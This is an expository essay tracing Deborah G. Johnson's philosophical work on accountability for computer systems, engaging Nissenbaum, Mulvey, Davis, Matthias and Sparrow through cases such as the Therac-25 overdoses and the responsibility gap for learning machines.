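# Deborah G. Johnson on accountability for computer systems and algorithms

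## What computer professionals owe the public: Johnson's work from 1985 to 1992

Deborah G. Johnson is a philosopher and one of the founders of computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with moral problems in making and using computers. She took her doctorate at the University of Kansas and taught at Old Dominion University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Georgia Institute of Technology before moving to the University of Virginia, where she is now an emeritus professor of applied ethics (Great Transition Initiative, *Deborah G. Johnson*). For four decades she has written about who is accountable when a computer system does harm. Being accountable here means having to explain and justify one's conduct to others, who may judge it and impose consequences. Johnson argues that people and organisations must do this, and that they can do it only where norms define what they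 owe and to whom. Noorman and Verdicchio (2025), introducing a volume of essays on her work, likewise describe humans as the only full moral agents, though they add "for now".

### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue over a software failure often mean different things by "responsible." Johnson's textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985; fourth edition 2009) separates four senses of the word. Pecorino's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values* gives the definitions in course notes that follow the third edition (2001). Role-responsibility is what others expect a person to do because of a job or social position. A person is causally responsible for an event if something they did or failed to do brought it about, whether or not they were at fault. A person is blameworthy if they did wrong, often by neglecting a role-responsibility, and the wrong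 led to the harm. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm.

Strict liability obliges a company to pay without any proof that it did wrong. Negligence requires that someone fell short of the standard for their profession or position, and that harm followed. Pecorino's notes connect strict liability with mass-market products and negligence with services, such as writing a program for one client. A consultant who adapts a packaged program to a client's needs supplies both a product and a service, so a failure can raise both kinds of claim. Distinctions like these owe much to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose analysis underlies many discussions of responsibility in computing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*.

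An example in the University of Cape Town's *Ensuring Accountability* (2010), a set of teaching notes, helps to show how the senses of responsibility differ. Kim invests a large amount in the market and her company loses money, though she has done everything her job required. She is causally responsible for the loss, but she is not to blame because she met her role-responsibility. Now suppose the software she relied on was faulty. Its designer is to blame if the fault came from neglecting part of a designer's job, such as running a test that any competent designer would have run. If the designer did the job properly and the fault still occurred, nobody is to blame. A court might still make the software company pay. Under strict liability, the court would ask only whether the product was defective, whereas in a negligence claim it would ask whether the designer skipped the test.

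In Kim's case, blame and negligence both depend on a standard set beforehand. Without a shared view of how much testing a designer should do, no one has clearly done wrong, even though the company has lost money. Medicine and law have long had bodies that set such standards, but in 1985 it was much less clear what programmers owed and to whom. In her early writing, Johnson looks for an answer first in the rules a society already has, and then in the idea of a profession.

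### Old rules in new settings

Johnson became interested in computer ethics through a disagreement with Walter Maner, the colleague at Old Dominion who named the field. In the later 1970s Maner held that computers create wholly new moral problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Johnson thought instead that they give old problems "a new twist". On the first page of her 1985 textbook she wrote that computers "pose new versions of standard moral problems and moral dilemmas". The book appeared in a series on occupational ethics and quickly became the main text for university courses in the English-speaking world. If computers only raise old problems in new forms, then computer ethics is about human beings and society, including what people value, what they expect of one another, and how they share out rights and duties.

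Johnson drew the practical consequence in "Computers and Ethics", a 1991 article in the magazine *National Forum*. Businesses, homes, schools and criminal-justice systems already have their own social arrangements when computers arrive, so making policy for computers calls, "in part at least", for "extending, modifying, or adapting extant rules" (quoted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database). A hospital that moves its patient records onto a computer, for instance, already has rules of confidentiality. It has to work out what those rules require of a database rather than start from scratch.

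James Moor (1985), the other philosopher whose work that year shaped the field, argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* that computers give people choices for which they have no policy, or only a poor one. Moor called these gaps "policy vacuums" and made filling them a central task of computer ethics. Moor and Johnson differed in emphasis, but their positions overlap, since Moor counted a badly fitting rule as a vacuum and Johnson allowed for modifying rules as well as extending them. Maner's reply is harder for Johnson to accommodate. Maner argued that when no good analogy links a new case to an old one, people have nothing to extend and must find new principles.

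A case from Johnson's later book *Computer Ethics* shows the difficulty. When institutions first stored files on mainframe computers, they had no formal rules about who might read them (Johnson, 2001). Under the nearest existing practice, most paper files in an office did not count as the personal property of the employee who kept them. Extending that practice would have left electronic files open, whereas most people now think it obvious that such files are private. Software ownership went more smoothly, because lawyers and judges stretched copyright, patent and trade secrecy law to cover programs. In the 2001 edition, Johnson calls the view that applying traditional norms is all anyone needs to do the "traditionalist account". The 1991 article made a weaker claim, qualified by the words "in part at least".

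Her emphasis on continuity was also tactical. In the preface to *Computer Ethics* (Johnson and Miller 2009), she recalls that her job in the early days seemed to be countering hype about a computer revolution, and that one of her strategies was to stress whatever stayed the same. She adds that pretty dramatic changes have occurred since.

By 1985, computing's professional societies had codes of conduct, and Johnson gave these a prominent place in *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*, an anthology she edited that year with John W. Snapper. Mitcham (1995), in *Computers, Information and Ethics*, calls it an "important first collection". According to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*, written by someone who had taught from the book, six of the eight pieces in the first part are codes of computing associations. Of the other two, one covers what professional societies should do about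 ethics, and the other is by the philosopher John Ladd, who in his title calls the quest for a professional code "An Intellectual and Moral Confusion". The second part is about responsibility, mostly liability, and the rest of the book covers privacy, power and the ownership of software.

### Where would a special duty come from?

A professional society's code of ethics records what its members say they owe the public. In her 1992 essay "Do Engineers Have Social Responsibilities?", Johnson asks whether engineers really have such duties. The essay appeared in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, and Weckert (2007) reprints it in *Computer Ethics*. She uses "social responsibilities" to mean duties to protect the safety and welfare of society, for example by refusing to work on a project or blowing the whistle on wrongdoing. Many American engineering codes call this duty paramount, and Johnson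 asks where it comes from and what exactly it demands. She uses Hart's notion of role-responsibility to make the question more precise, asking whether the duty attaches to the role of engineer itself, regardless of employer.

Engineers' working conditions make this hard to answer. Most engineers work for large corporations or government agencies, on small parts of big projects and under someone else's authority, and they may never see the product in use. Professors, journalists and clergy have employers too, but professors have academic freedom, clergy may keep confidences, and the public largely accepts a journalist's refusal to name a source. Engineers have no comparable protection, and those who speak out about a danger may lose their jobs and struggle to find others.

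Johnson finds that engineering does not fit an account of such duties that writers on the professions often give. In that account, society grants a profession certain privileges, and the profession promises in return to serve the public. First, engineers receive no exclusive privilege. Anyone who has the resources and follows the regulations may build a bridge, and in practice corporations do so. Licensed engineers are the exception, since many regulations require their signature on the plans, but by the 1980 figures Johnson cites, only 300,000 of at least 1.5 million American engineers held a licence. Second, engineers could not keep the promise, because they seldom have the final say over what a company builds or sells. Johnson grants that a profession could make the promise as a body, but American engineering has no single organisation and few means of regulating itself.

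Johnson does keep a test of fairness from the bargain. If a society gives engineers broad responsibility for safety, it must also give them matching power, and if it expects them to take unusual risks, it must warn them before they enter the profession. It could just as fairly treat them as mere employees, an option she mentions but does not recommend.

In 1983 Kenneth Alpern had proposed a different ground, in ordinary morality. He argued that everyone should take due care to avoid contributing to significant harm, and that the greater the harm they might contribute to, the more care they owe. Engineers owe more care than most because their work can hurt a great many people. Johnson sees the appeal of this but objects that the principle does not single out engineers as engineers. It covers anyone in a position to do great harm, and in an engineering firm that means the managers above all.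 She discusses the Ford Pinto, whose engineers told management they were worried about the placing of the petrol tank and recommended a part that would make the car safer. Management left the part out because of its judgment of the market. The philosopher Richard De George held that the engineers had done what they should, because knowing how to calculate a risk does not make someone an expert on whether the risk is acceptable. Johnson does not excuse engineers so completely, and allows that they and their managers may both be responsible.

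Johnson thinks Alpern's argument overlooks the role of the profession. Building on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, she distinguishes three levels at which people justify professional conduct. A doctor who refuses to help a patient die can appeal to a duty that doctors have. That duty is justified as part of a system of medical practice, and the system is justified by the good it serves, human health. Alpern goes straight from the highest level to the individual engineer. This matters because the highest good does not settle what a profession must look like. Law serves justice, for example, but justice does not require the American system of opposing advocates, and a different system could serve it through lawyers with quite different duties. The good can still rule out some arrangements, such as a medical profession whose members removed limbs on request.

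Finding a special duty of engineers therefore requires looking at how the profession works, and there the signals conflict. The codes put the public first, while employers ask for loyalty to the company. The law rarely holds engineers liable except for gross malpractice, and even then the liability usually falls on a company. Johnson, who writes that Alpern "was sort of right", concludes that American engineers have no special social responsibilities as engineers, but that they have them as persons with expert knowledge who contribute to dangerous projects through their jobs.

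This conclusion goes a little further than her evidence. Conflicting signals make a duty ambiguous, which is how Johnson describes the situation a few pages earlier. A profession whose codes declare a duty paramount has at least begun to assign that duty, and an engineer who joins a society and accepts its code has arguably promised to follow it. But an engineer can usually practise without joining, and a duty that engineers can escape by staying out of a society is hardly a duty of engineers as such. Johnson seems to be right on that narrower point, at least about the unlicensed majority.

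The label matters a good deal to Johnson, even though an engineer who knows of a danger ought to speak up either way. If human well-being and safety are the ends of engineering, then whether to work on weapons is a question for the profession to debate, and individual engineers need not settle it alone. The profession would also have grounds to reject the idea that engineers are "guns for hire", who leave all responsibility with whoever pays them. Johnson claims only that arguments on either side must begin from what engineering is for. She does not claim to have refuted the "guns for hire" idea or to have shown that engineers should have stronger duties.

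### From engineers to programmers

The 1992 essay does not discuss programmers, but its argument applies even more strongly to computing. Programmers did not need a licence to practise, as doctors and lawyers do, and computing in 1992 lacked even the licensed minority that engineering had. Anyone could write a program and sell it. The idea of a bargain with society therefore fails for computing, because society gave computer professionals no privilege that it withheld from everyone else. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society in the field, did adopt a new code in 1992, but it had no power to stop anyone from programming. Johnson and three colleagues published a guide to using the code the next year.

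By skipping an important test, the designer in Kim's story took a risk with other people's money and may have neglected a duty to an employer. Both are grounds for blame. It is much less clear that the designer failed as a computer professional, because computing had no settled professional duty covering such a case.

Donald Gotterbarn, who sat on the committee that wrote the ACM's new code, asked more of programmers. In a 2001 essay that Weckert also reprints, he considers an accounting system that did everything a middle manager had requested but did not meet its users' needs. Gotterbarn argues that the professional who built it had an obligation to the client, the users and the taxpayers to make sure it met those needs. He still has to explain where this obligation comes from, because Johnson argues in her essay that a statement in a code is not enough to establish one for engineers.

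Johnson later moved some way in Gotterbarn's direction. The 2001 edition of her textbook describes a manager who realises that an all-male team has filled a children's game with macho men and sexy women. Johnson comments that computer professionals have "a collective responsibility to ensure that computing serves humanity well". In 1992 she had denied that American engineering was set up to bear a responsibility collectively, and computing was hardly better organised for it. Her later claim is easier to defend as a proposal for what the profession should become. By the fairness test of the 1992 essay, such a proposal would require a public that wants programmers to answer for safety to give them the standing to refuse unsafe work.

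## Many hands and missing standards: the work of Johnson, Nissenbaum and Mulvey from 1994 to 2001

The story of Kim's bad investment has one designer, who either ran a test or skipped it, but most software comes from teams. In the 1990s, Johnson and two colleagues asked who has to answer for a program's failure when no one person wrote, checked and sold it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who later moved to Cornell Tech, studied what stops people from answering for such failures. John Mulvey, an operations researcher at Princeton, worked with Johnson on what standards the designers of such programs should meet.

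Johnson and Nissenbaum also edited *Computers, Ethics and Social Values*, a 714-page anthology (Kling 1999) that Prentice Hall published in 1995. According to its blurb, the book is for students, computer professionals and policy makers, and combines theory and real cases with a "wide diversity of opinions". Its stated purpose is to get readers thinking about how computers can do good and not harm. It includes Nissenbaum's "Should I Copy My Neighbor's Software?", but that piece is about copying rather than accountability. Because the anthology collects differing opinions, the articles that the two editors published separately in the same years are a better guide to their own views. They knew each other's work, since Johnson read a draft of Nissenbaum's 1996 article, which cites an earlier report by Johnson and Mulvey.

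### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum made her argument in "Computing and Accountability" (1994) and again in the longer "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). She feared that as institutions handed more tasks to computers, fewer people would answer for the resulting harm. She valued accountability because it is "a powerful tool for bringing about better practices", a line Kari Gwen Coleman quotes in an early entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

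She starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis of fault, which Johnson and Snapper had reprinted in their 1985 anthology. For Feinberg, a person is at fault for a harm if they caused it by acting carelessly or with bad intent, and if it was the kind of harm that made the act wrong. A technician who leaves a cable across a corridor is at fault if someone trips over it, but not if a colleague misses a train because they stopped to pick it up. With software, different people often meet different conditions. Usually a programmer makes the careless decision and a user later performs the act that sets off the harm.

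This is the problem of many hands. Nissenbaum returned to it with three co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the levels at which she had found it. Inside a company, no one person makes every decision about a product. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules and often add code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs and on hardware, so investigators may struggle to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

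Bugs are another barrier. Nissenbaum says programmers treat them as "natural hazards of any substantial system", and people rarely blame anyone for a natural hazard. She accepts that large programs will contain errors, but objects that without clear standards of negligence, nobody separates the errors that careful work would have caught from the rest. Which errors count as negligent also changes with experience. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were then so new that Batya Friedman, writing in 1990, could seriously ask whether he had been negligent, but hardly anyone would accept the same excuse today.

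People also blame the computer itself. It is often the nearest cause of the harm, and it may be doing a job that a person used to answer for. Once people have found one explanation, they tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but intends nothing.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claimed the full rights of owners while refusing the duties that makers of other goods accept. Many used "shrink-wrap" licences, which buyers accepted by opening the package, to deny responsibility for what their programs did.

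### The Therac-25

Nissenbaum works through the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them later died. Investigators found at least two serious coding errors and a faulty microswitch. The machine also had obscure error messages and lacked hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that could have stopped it from firing unsafely. The manufacturer, AECL, had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and in at least two cases the hospitals were negligent. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she therefore failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

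Nissenbaum refuses to call the deaths an accident, although they had many causes. In passages that Pecorino reproduces in *Information Technologies and Accountability*, she names the operator who denied that the machine could have burned anyone, the software engineers, the quality assurance staff and the company's executives. She holds that all of them should have answered for the deaths, "though not in equal measure". Accepting the deaths as "agentless mishaps", she writes, would erode accountability further. Her explanation is partly psychological. Because so many people were involved, the key individuals felt less responsible than they were.

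She proposes remedies for these barriers. Investigators should presume that someone is accountable for a malfunction until careful inquiry shows that nobody was at fault. The field should write guidelines for producing safer and more reliable systems, which would give courts and colleagues a standard for telling negligent errors from innocent ones. The law should impose strict liability for defective consumer software and for any software that greatly affects people's lives. She also wants people to keep accountability distinct from the duty to pay compensation.

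The proposals to separate accountability from payment and to require more payment support each other. If AECL had owed the injured patients money regardless of fault, the patients would not have had to wait while experts worked out whether the microswitch or the code was to blame. The engineers would still have owed an explanation, and they might have given it more readily because the company would have had to pay whatever they said. But strict liability does not set a standard for how much testing is enough.

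### The pension fund

Johnson and Mulvey (1995), in *Accountability and computer decision systems*, took up that question for programs that make or recommend decisions. They work from a short hypothetical scenario, similar to one used at a 1994 workshop on ethics in modelling that Johnson helped to organise. In the workshop's version, retold in *A Covenant with Transparency*, Rosemary has managed pension accounts for ten years and now runs the fund of a large car manufacturer. Every indicator she trusts points to a long fall in the stock market. Her firm's expert system, a program that applies stored rules to the week's economic figures, recommends putting 90 per cent of the fund into stocks. She rechecks her figures and gets the same advice. She cannot follow the program's reasoning, or even tell whether it is working properly.

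Almost any outcome could hurt Rosemary. If she follows the program's advice and it is right, her employer may think she merely carries out the program's instructions. If it is wrong, she looks incompetent for having trusted it, and retired car workers may lose income. If she overrules the program and the market falls, she may look like a gambler who got lucky, and if the market rises, she could lose her job.

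Naval officers faced a real choice of this kind in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Officers on two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did not dispute the cruiser's reading because they assumed that its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

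In a passage preserved by the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Johnson and Mulvey say they will analyse their scenario in two ways, beginning with "the role of norms in attributions of responsibility". Because of their experience with other products, users expect the makers of a system to accept responsibility after a disaster. Makers reply that they cannot control how people use what they sell. In a case like Rosemary's, neither side is unreasonable. Whether the designer did wrong depends on whether designers must explain a program's reasoning to those who rely on it, or warn them when its advice is unreliable, and no shared standard settled that.

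On Coleman's reading, in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the missing norms that worried Johnson and Mulvey underlie all four of Nissenbaum's barriers. If nobody has said what each contributor must do, it is hard to tell which of the many hands is at fault. Without programming standards, a negligent error looks like any other bug. Users who do not know what to expect of a system will blame the system when it disappoints them. If no one has settled when owners must pay, the injured bear the cost.

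They also analyze the relationships between the people involved. The pensioners deal with the investment company but not with the program or its designers, so they will look to the company, and to Rosemary, for an answer. For the designer and the client, Johnson and Mulvey propose a fiduciary model, a relationship of trust like that between doctor and patient. It suits cases where one side has special expertise and the other seeks it to make better decisions. The two sides share decisions over a continuing relationship, so a designer could not just deliver what the contract specified and leave.

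This model protects the pensioners less, because they are not the designer's clients. A firm and its designer might trust each other completely and still agree on a system that takes more risk than the pensioners would want. Johnson and Mulvey rely on professional self-regulation to protect people in that position. They conclude that system designers should articulate standards of behaviour as part of becoming a profession, since otherwise accountability will remain ad hoc. They expect the public to trust decision systems more as a result of such standards. Designers would then have to build the means of self-regulation that Johnson, in 1992, had found American engineers lacked.

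*A Covenant with Transparency* also points out that even a good code of conduct gives outsiders no way to check that designers are following it. It recommends that designers document models in plain English, state their assumptions in a form that users can test, and let users inspect the parts. Rosemary could then see whether the program's result reflected something she had missed or was wrong. This would help her, but it would also make her own mistakes harder to excuse.

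### Y2K and the duties of a role

The "Y2K" problem was a global example of many hands at the end of the decade. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Johnson discusses the problem in the accountability chapter of her 2001 textbook, which Pecorino's course page summarises. Everyone who produced, sold or used the technology was causally responsible, she argues, but the inventors of computers were not to blame because they could not have known how widely people would use them. Computer professionals looked blameworthy because they had known about the problem and had not acted in good time, yet they repaired the systems and the expected disaster did not happen.

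Johnson judges the professionals rather leniently. Preventing a disaster does not show that they were right to wait, and late repairs can be expensive. Applying the test in her own textbook would mean asking whether someone's role required them to raise the alarm earlier. A programmer hired in 1975 to write a payroll system probably had no such duty, but a manager who knew in 1995 that the system was still running and would fail is harder to excuse.

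To make computing less risky, Johnson proposes that organisations spell out the role-responsibilities of everyone involved, make sure that those people understand how their work affects others, and hold them liable when they fail in their roles. The same chapter shows that liability can depend heavily on how a role is defined. In early cases, American courts compared internet service providers to newspapers, which have editorial control, and held that they could be liable for defamatory messages posted by users. Johnson thinks they are more like telephone companies, which carry messages but are not responsible for what callers say.

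In another of Johnson's cases, a player in an online game altered the code, took control of other players' characters and subjected them to a virtual rape. Johnson holds the player accountable because he broke the rules of the game, exposed people to violence without their consent and did them real harm. She does not blame the computer, because she sees it as the instrument people use to perform such acts.

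Nissenbaum and Johnson both want clearer standards, and both would use liability. But Nissenbaum's strict liability needs no proof of fault, whereas Johnson's third step applies only when someone has failed in a role. The difference matters most to victims. After the Therac-25 overdoses, Johnson's rule would have required someone to show which duty each party had neglected, which would have taken a long time because there were so many faults. Johnson's approach has the advantage before anyone is hurt, because a tester who knows that approving the safety analysis is their job has a reason to read it. Strict liability also helps Rosemary less than it would a radiation patient. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is not obviously a defect, so she needs a designer with a duty to explain how the forecast works.

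### Does shared work dissolve responsibility?

The philosopher Michael Davis, who had read a draft of Nissenbaum's 1996 article, thinks talk of many hands makes excuses too easy. The title of Davis (2010), *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, adapts an old joke in which an egg thief calls out from a henhouse that only chickens are inside. Davis argues that no fact about technology or organisations can by itself prevent engineers from being responsible, because they can take on responsibility.

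Davis traces the phrase "many hands" to Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1987 about the difficulty of identifying which government officials were responsible for a policy. Davis points out that this difficulty is a lack of knowledge, mainly among outsiders. When a committee decides by majority vote, the public may not know whom to hold responsible, but each member knows how they voted. Someone can also accept responsibility without knowing exactly what they contributed, as President Truman did when he said that the buck stopped with him.

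Davis says that Nissenbaum confuses many hands with many causes in discussing the Therac-25. Engineers build in redundancy, so most engineering disasters need several independent failures. He adds that responsibility, unlike a weight, does not get lighter when more people carry it. Ten people can split a bill for damages, but each may still owe a full explanation of their own part. Their responsibility also begins before anyone has established fault. A careful driver who hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars has done nothing wrong, but ought to stop and see what can be done. Davis thinks AECL's engineers likewise had to investigate as soon as their machine seemed to be involved, and he credits the company with producing a detailed analysis.

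Much of Davis's argument against the claim that complexity rules out responsibility is persuasive, but it counts less against Nissenbaum, whom Davis cites as an example of those who make that claim. She had insisted that people should not mistake obscured accountability for an absence of blame, and had listed the people who should have answered for the Therac-25. The two differ more over whether people will accept responsibility without pressure. The Therac-25 case is awkward for Davis on this point, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists inadequate investigation and follow-up of accident reports among the causes of the overdoses. Whatever duty AECL's engineers had, the inquiry came too late for some patients. A duty that people take on for themselves gives others only weak protection unless someone outside can require them to account for what they did.

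Davis's argument is still useful to Johnson. He treats engineering codes as evidence, though not decisive evidence, of duties that engineers have taken on, such as acknowledging their errors. If he is right that a group can acquire duties by accepting them, the standards that Johnson and Mulvey asked for could carry more weight than Johnson gave engineers' codes in 1992.

### The barriers and machine learning

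The problem of many hands persists in conventional engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in late 2018 and early 2019 as a recent example. Investigators pointed to design and human errors, organisational culture and poor training. Cooper and colleagues ask what happens to Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability when a program's behaviour comes from data as well as from rules that programmers write.

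Cooper and colleagues find that even more hands are now involved in making a system. One group may choose the data and define the task, another select and train the model, and a third watch how it behaves in use. Suppose that a small lender adapts a general-purpose model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects too many good applicants from one district. The data may have been skewed. The developers may have picked the version with the best average accuracy without checking results by district, or the lender may have used the model for something its maker never intended. The general-purpose model is itself the work of many hands. Still, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the source of such a harm as a technical challenge that people can meet.

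Reuse is also a problem for Johnson and Mulvey's remedy. Their fiduciary model assumes a designer who knows the client, but the maker of a widely shared model may never hear of the lender, let alone the applicants. Cooper and colleagues note that standards of care are harder to develop when people do not know to whom they owe that care. They think audits and similar standards help but do not guarantee accountability on their own. They also warn that involving users in design, which Johnson and Mulvey's shared decision-making might encourage, lets others shift blame onto those users when the system harms them.

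People still blame the computer, but in new terms. Developers describe their systems as intelligent, which suggests an agent that could be at fault. Cooper and colleagues object that even the well-meant phrase "accountable algorithms" places responsibility on the technology and not on those who develop, own or run it.

Bugs have changed most since 1996, when calling an error a bug was often plainly a way to avoid blame. A statistical model will make some mistakes even when everyone has done good work, and developers distrust one that scores 100 per cent because it has probably fitted its training data too closely. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94 per cent of the time in tests. Its makers would expect about 60 wrong results among 1,000 patients, and could describe every one of them as normal. If the system did markedly worse in a clinic, they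 might blame a bug even if the real cause was negligence or a group of patients unlike those in the training data. Even if the system performed as promised, someone decided that 60 mistakes in 1,000 were few enough to put it into use, and patients can ask that person to justify the decision.

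## Learning machines and the responsibility gap: Johnson's reply from 2005 to 2019

Andreas Matthias (2004) also uses a program that looks for cancer in *The responsibility gap*, the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. The program examines lung tissue in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has made it cautious, so it very rarely misses a cancer but sometimes tells healthy people that they are ill, which can cost them a lot of money and cause them great distress. Matthias argues that the programmer did the best anyone could, and nobody nearby is qualified to check the diagnosis. He calls cases like this a responsibility gap.

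### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias, who worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy, begins with ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns down their house, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns what a product will do from its operating manual, whether written or implicit. This transfers control of the product, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the user. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

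Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts adapt to passenger traffic. One lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The building's staff had not instructed the lift to keep him waiting either.

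More careful programming would not have helped. The lifts have to keep learning, because a conference may fill one floor this week and be gone the next, and they learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. Programmers can inspect and correct the symbolic rules in an older expert system, but no one can read what a neural network has learned, because it is stored in a mass of numerical weights. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler ones.

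In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He rejects holding the programmers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself responsible. He argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its programmers can control or predict what it does, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible. Yet he holds that a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for each death, since otherwise an army treats its enemies "like vermin". Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to hand that decision to machines too as battles become faster.

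Both arguments rest on the control requirement, the principle that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences and freedom to act.

### Designer, user and system

Johnson had recognised part of the difficulty by 2005, when she and the philosopher Thomas Powers published an article on technological complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it for the point that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say afterwards who was responsible. The next year, Johnson (2006) drew on other work with Powers to argue in *Computer systems* that computers are moral entities but not moral agents.

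Johnson takes five conditions for action from philosophy. An agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the inner state causes the outward behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed by it. Computer systems can meet the last four conditions, as when a computer's signal switches off a life-support machine. They fail the first because they have no mental states and so never form an intention. Two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, and a gun within reach, yet only one shoots her. Johnson attributes the difference to human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. A neural network may also be unpredictable, but nobody knows whether its unpredictability is the kind that matters morally.

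Johnson defines a technology as a sociotechnical system, meaning a physical object together with the people, knowledge and social practices that give it a use. Designers build their purposes into the object by making it respond in particular ways, so she does not consider technology neutral. A landmine can kill a child who steps on it years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. User, designer and object act together, and Johnson wants moral evaluation to cover all three.

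She applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns better ways of getting in. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but in her view this does not excuse them, because releasing something with unforeseeable consequences is itself risky behaviour. Matthias had set this kind of responsibility aside. He grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but calls that "a different point" from responsibility for what a particular lift did. Johnson focuses on the decision to release the machine. Her example makes her case rather easy, though, since planting worms in other people's computers is wrong however well the program works. The maker of the cancer program also takes a risk, but it may be a reasonable one if the patients would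 otherwise get no diagnosis.

People need standards to tell reasonable risks from careless ones. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare programs with stockbrokers and lawyers, who act on behalf of clients. A client can sue a broker who falls below a certain standard of diligence. Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation.

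### "Technology with No Human Responsibility?"

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014, in print 2015), Johnson responds directly to Matthias and Sparrow. She defends the philosopher Richard De George's claim that only the people who build, program, run, own or manage computers can be morally responsible for the results. An artificial agent that learns, and performs tasks without anyone's immediate control, seems to be a counterexample.

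Other writers had already proposed ways to fill the gap. Santoro and two colleagues rejected the control requirement, pointing out that people already assign responsibility without it in other settings. Nagenborg and colleagues argued that engineers have a professional responsibility for the machines they create, even those they cannot control. Hellström suggested that advanced robots might respond to praise and blame, which would make it more reasonable to hold them responsible. Johnson replies that this shows only that people may be inclined to treat robots as if they were responsible. She thinks none of these proposals addresses the reasoning that made the gap seem likely.

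Her own argument begins with how technology develops. Engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public all influence what gets built, and they want different things, so nobody can predict the outcome from the current state of the art. A 2012 US Department of Defense report, for example, suggested that military robots would develop less towards autonomy and more towards supporting human decisions. Designers can also keep some parts of a machine's behaviour under human control and leave others free.

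Johnson says that Matthias and Sparrow seem to think one technical advance automatically leads to the next. This is not quite fair to either of them, since Matthias expects people to keep using learning machines for their benefits, and Sparrow describes military pressures. Sparrow also argued that armies should not use these weapons, which would be pointless if they had no choice. Johnson's premise does count against Matthias's claim that giving up such machines is unrealistic, because many designs are possible between a lift that learns without limits and one that never learns.

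Johnson points out that even if people build a machine nobody understands or controls, they still have to decide whether to accept that nobody answers for it. A city could allow driverless cars whose manoeuvres their makers cannot always predict, and still require the makers to answer for every crash.

Johnson understands the responsibility at issue as accountability and, following the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, treats it as a relationship. Shared norms, rather than the machine's design, determine who owes whom an explanation, and people learn these norms from job descriptions, codes of conduct, user manuals and the wider culture. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them. When many parties are involved, each answers for its own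 contribution. In the future, people might hold robot manufacturers accountable, divide accountability among several parties, expect robots to explain themselves, or accept that no human is responsible. They will negotiate these arrangements while they develop, test and use the machines.

Johnson favours keeping humans responsible because this puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable. She worries that treating the gap as inevitable could make people comfortable with it and draw attention away from designing machines that humans can answer for. But she concedes that a gap is possible, because people could accept robots that nobody understands or answers for. If they did, she writes, it would be because certain parties pushed for that outcome and "won the day".

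Some parties have much more power in such negotiations than others. A patient who is wrongly told she has cancer probably had no say in the contract between the hospital and the software company. Matthias himself now emphasises power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

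### The Volkswagen fraud

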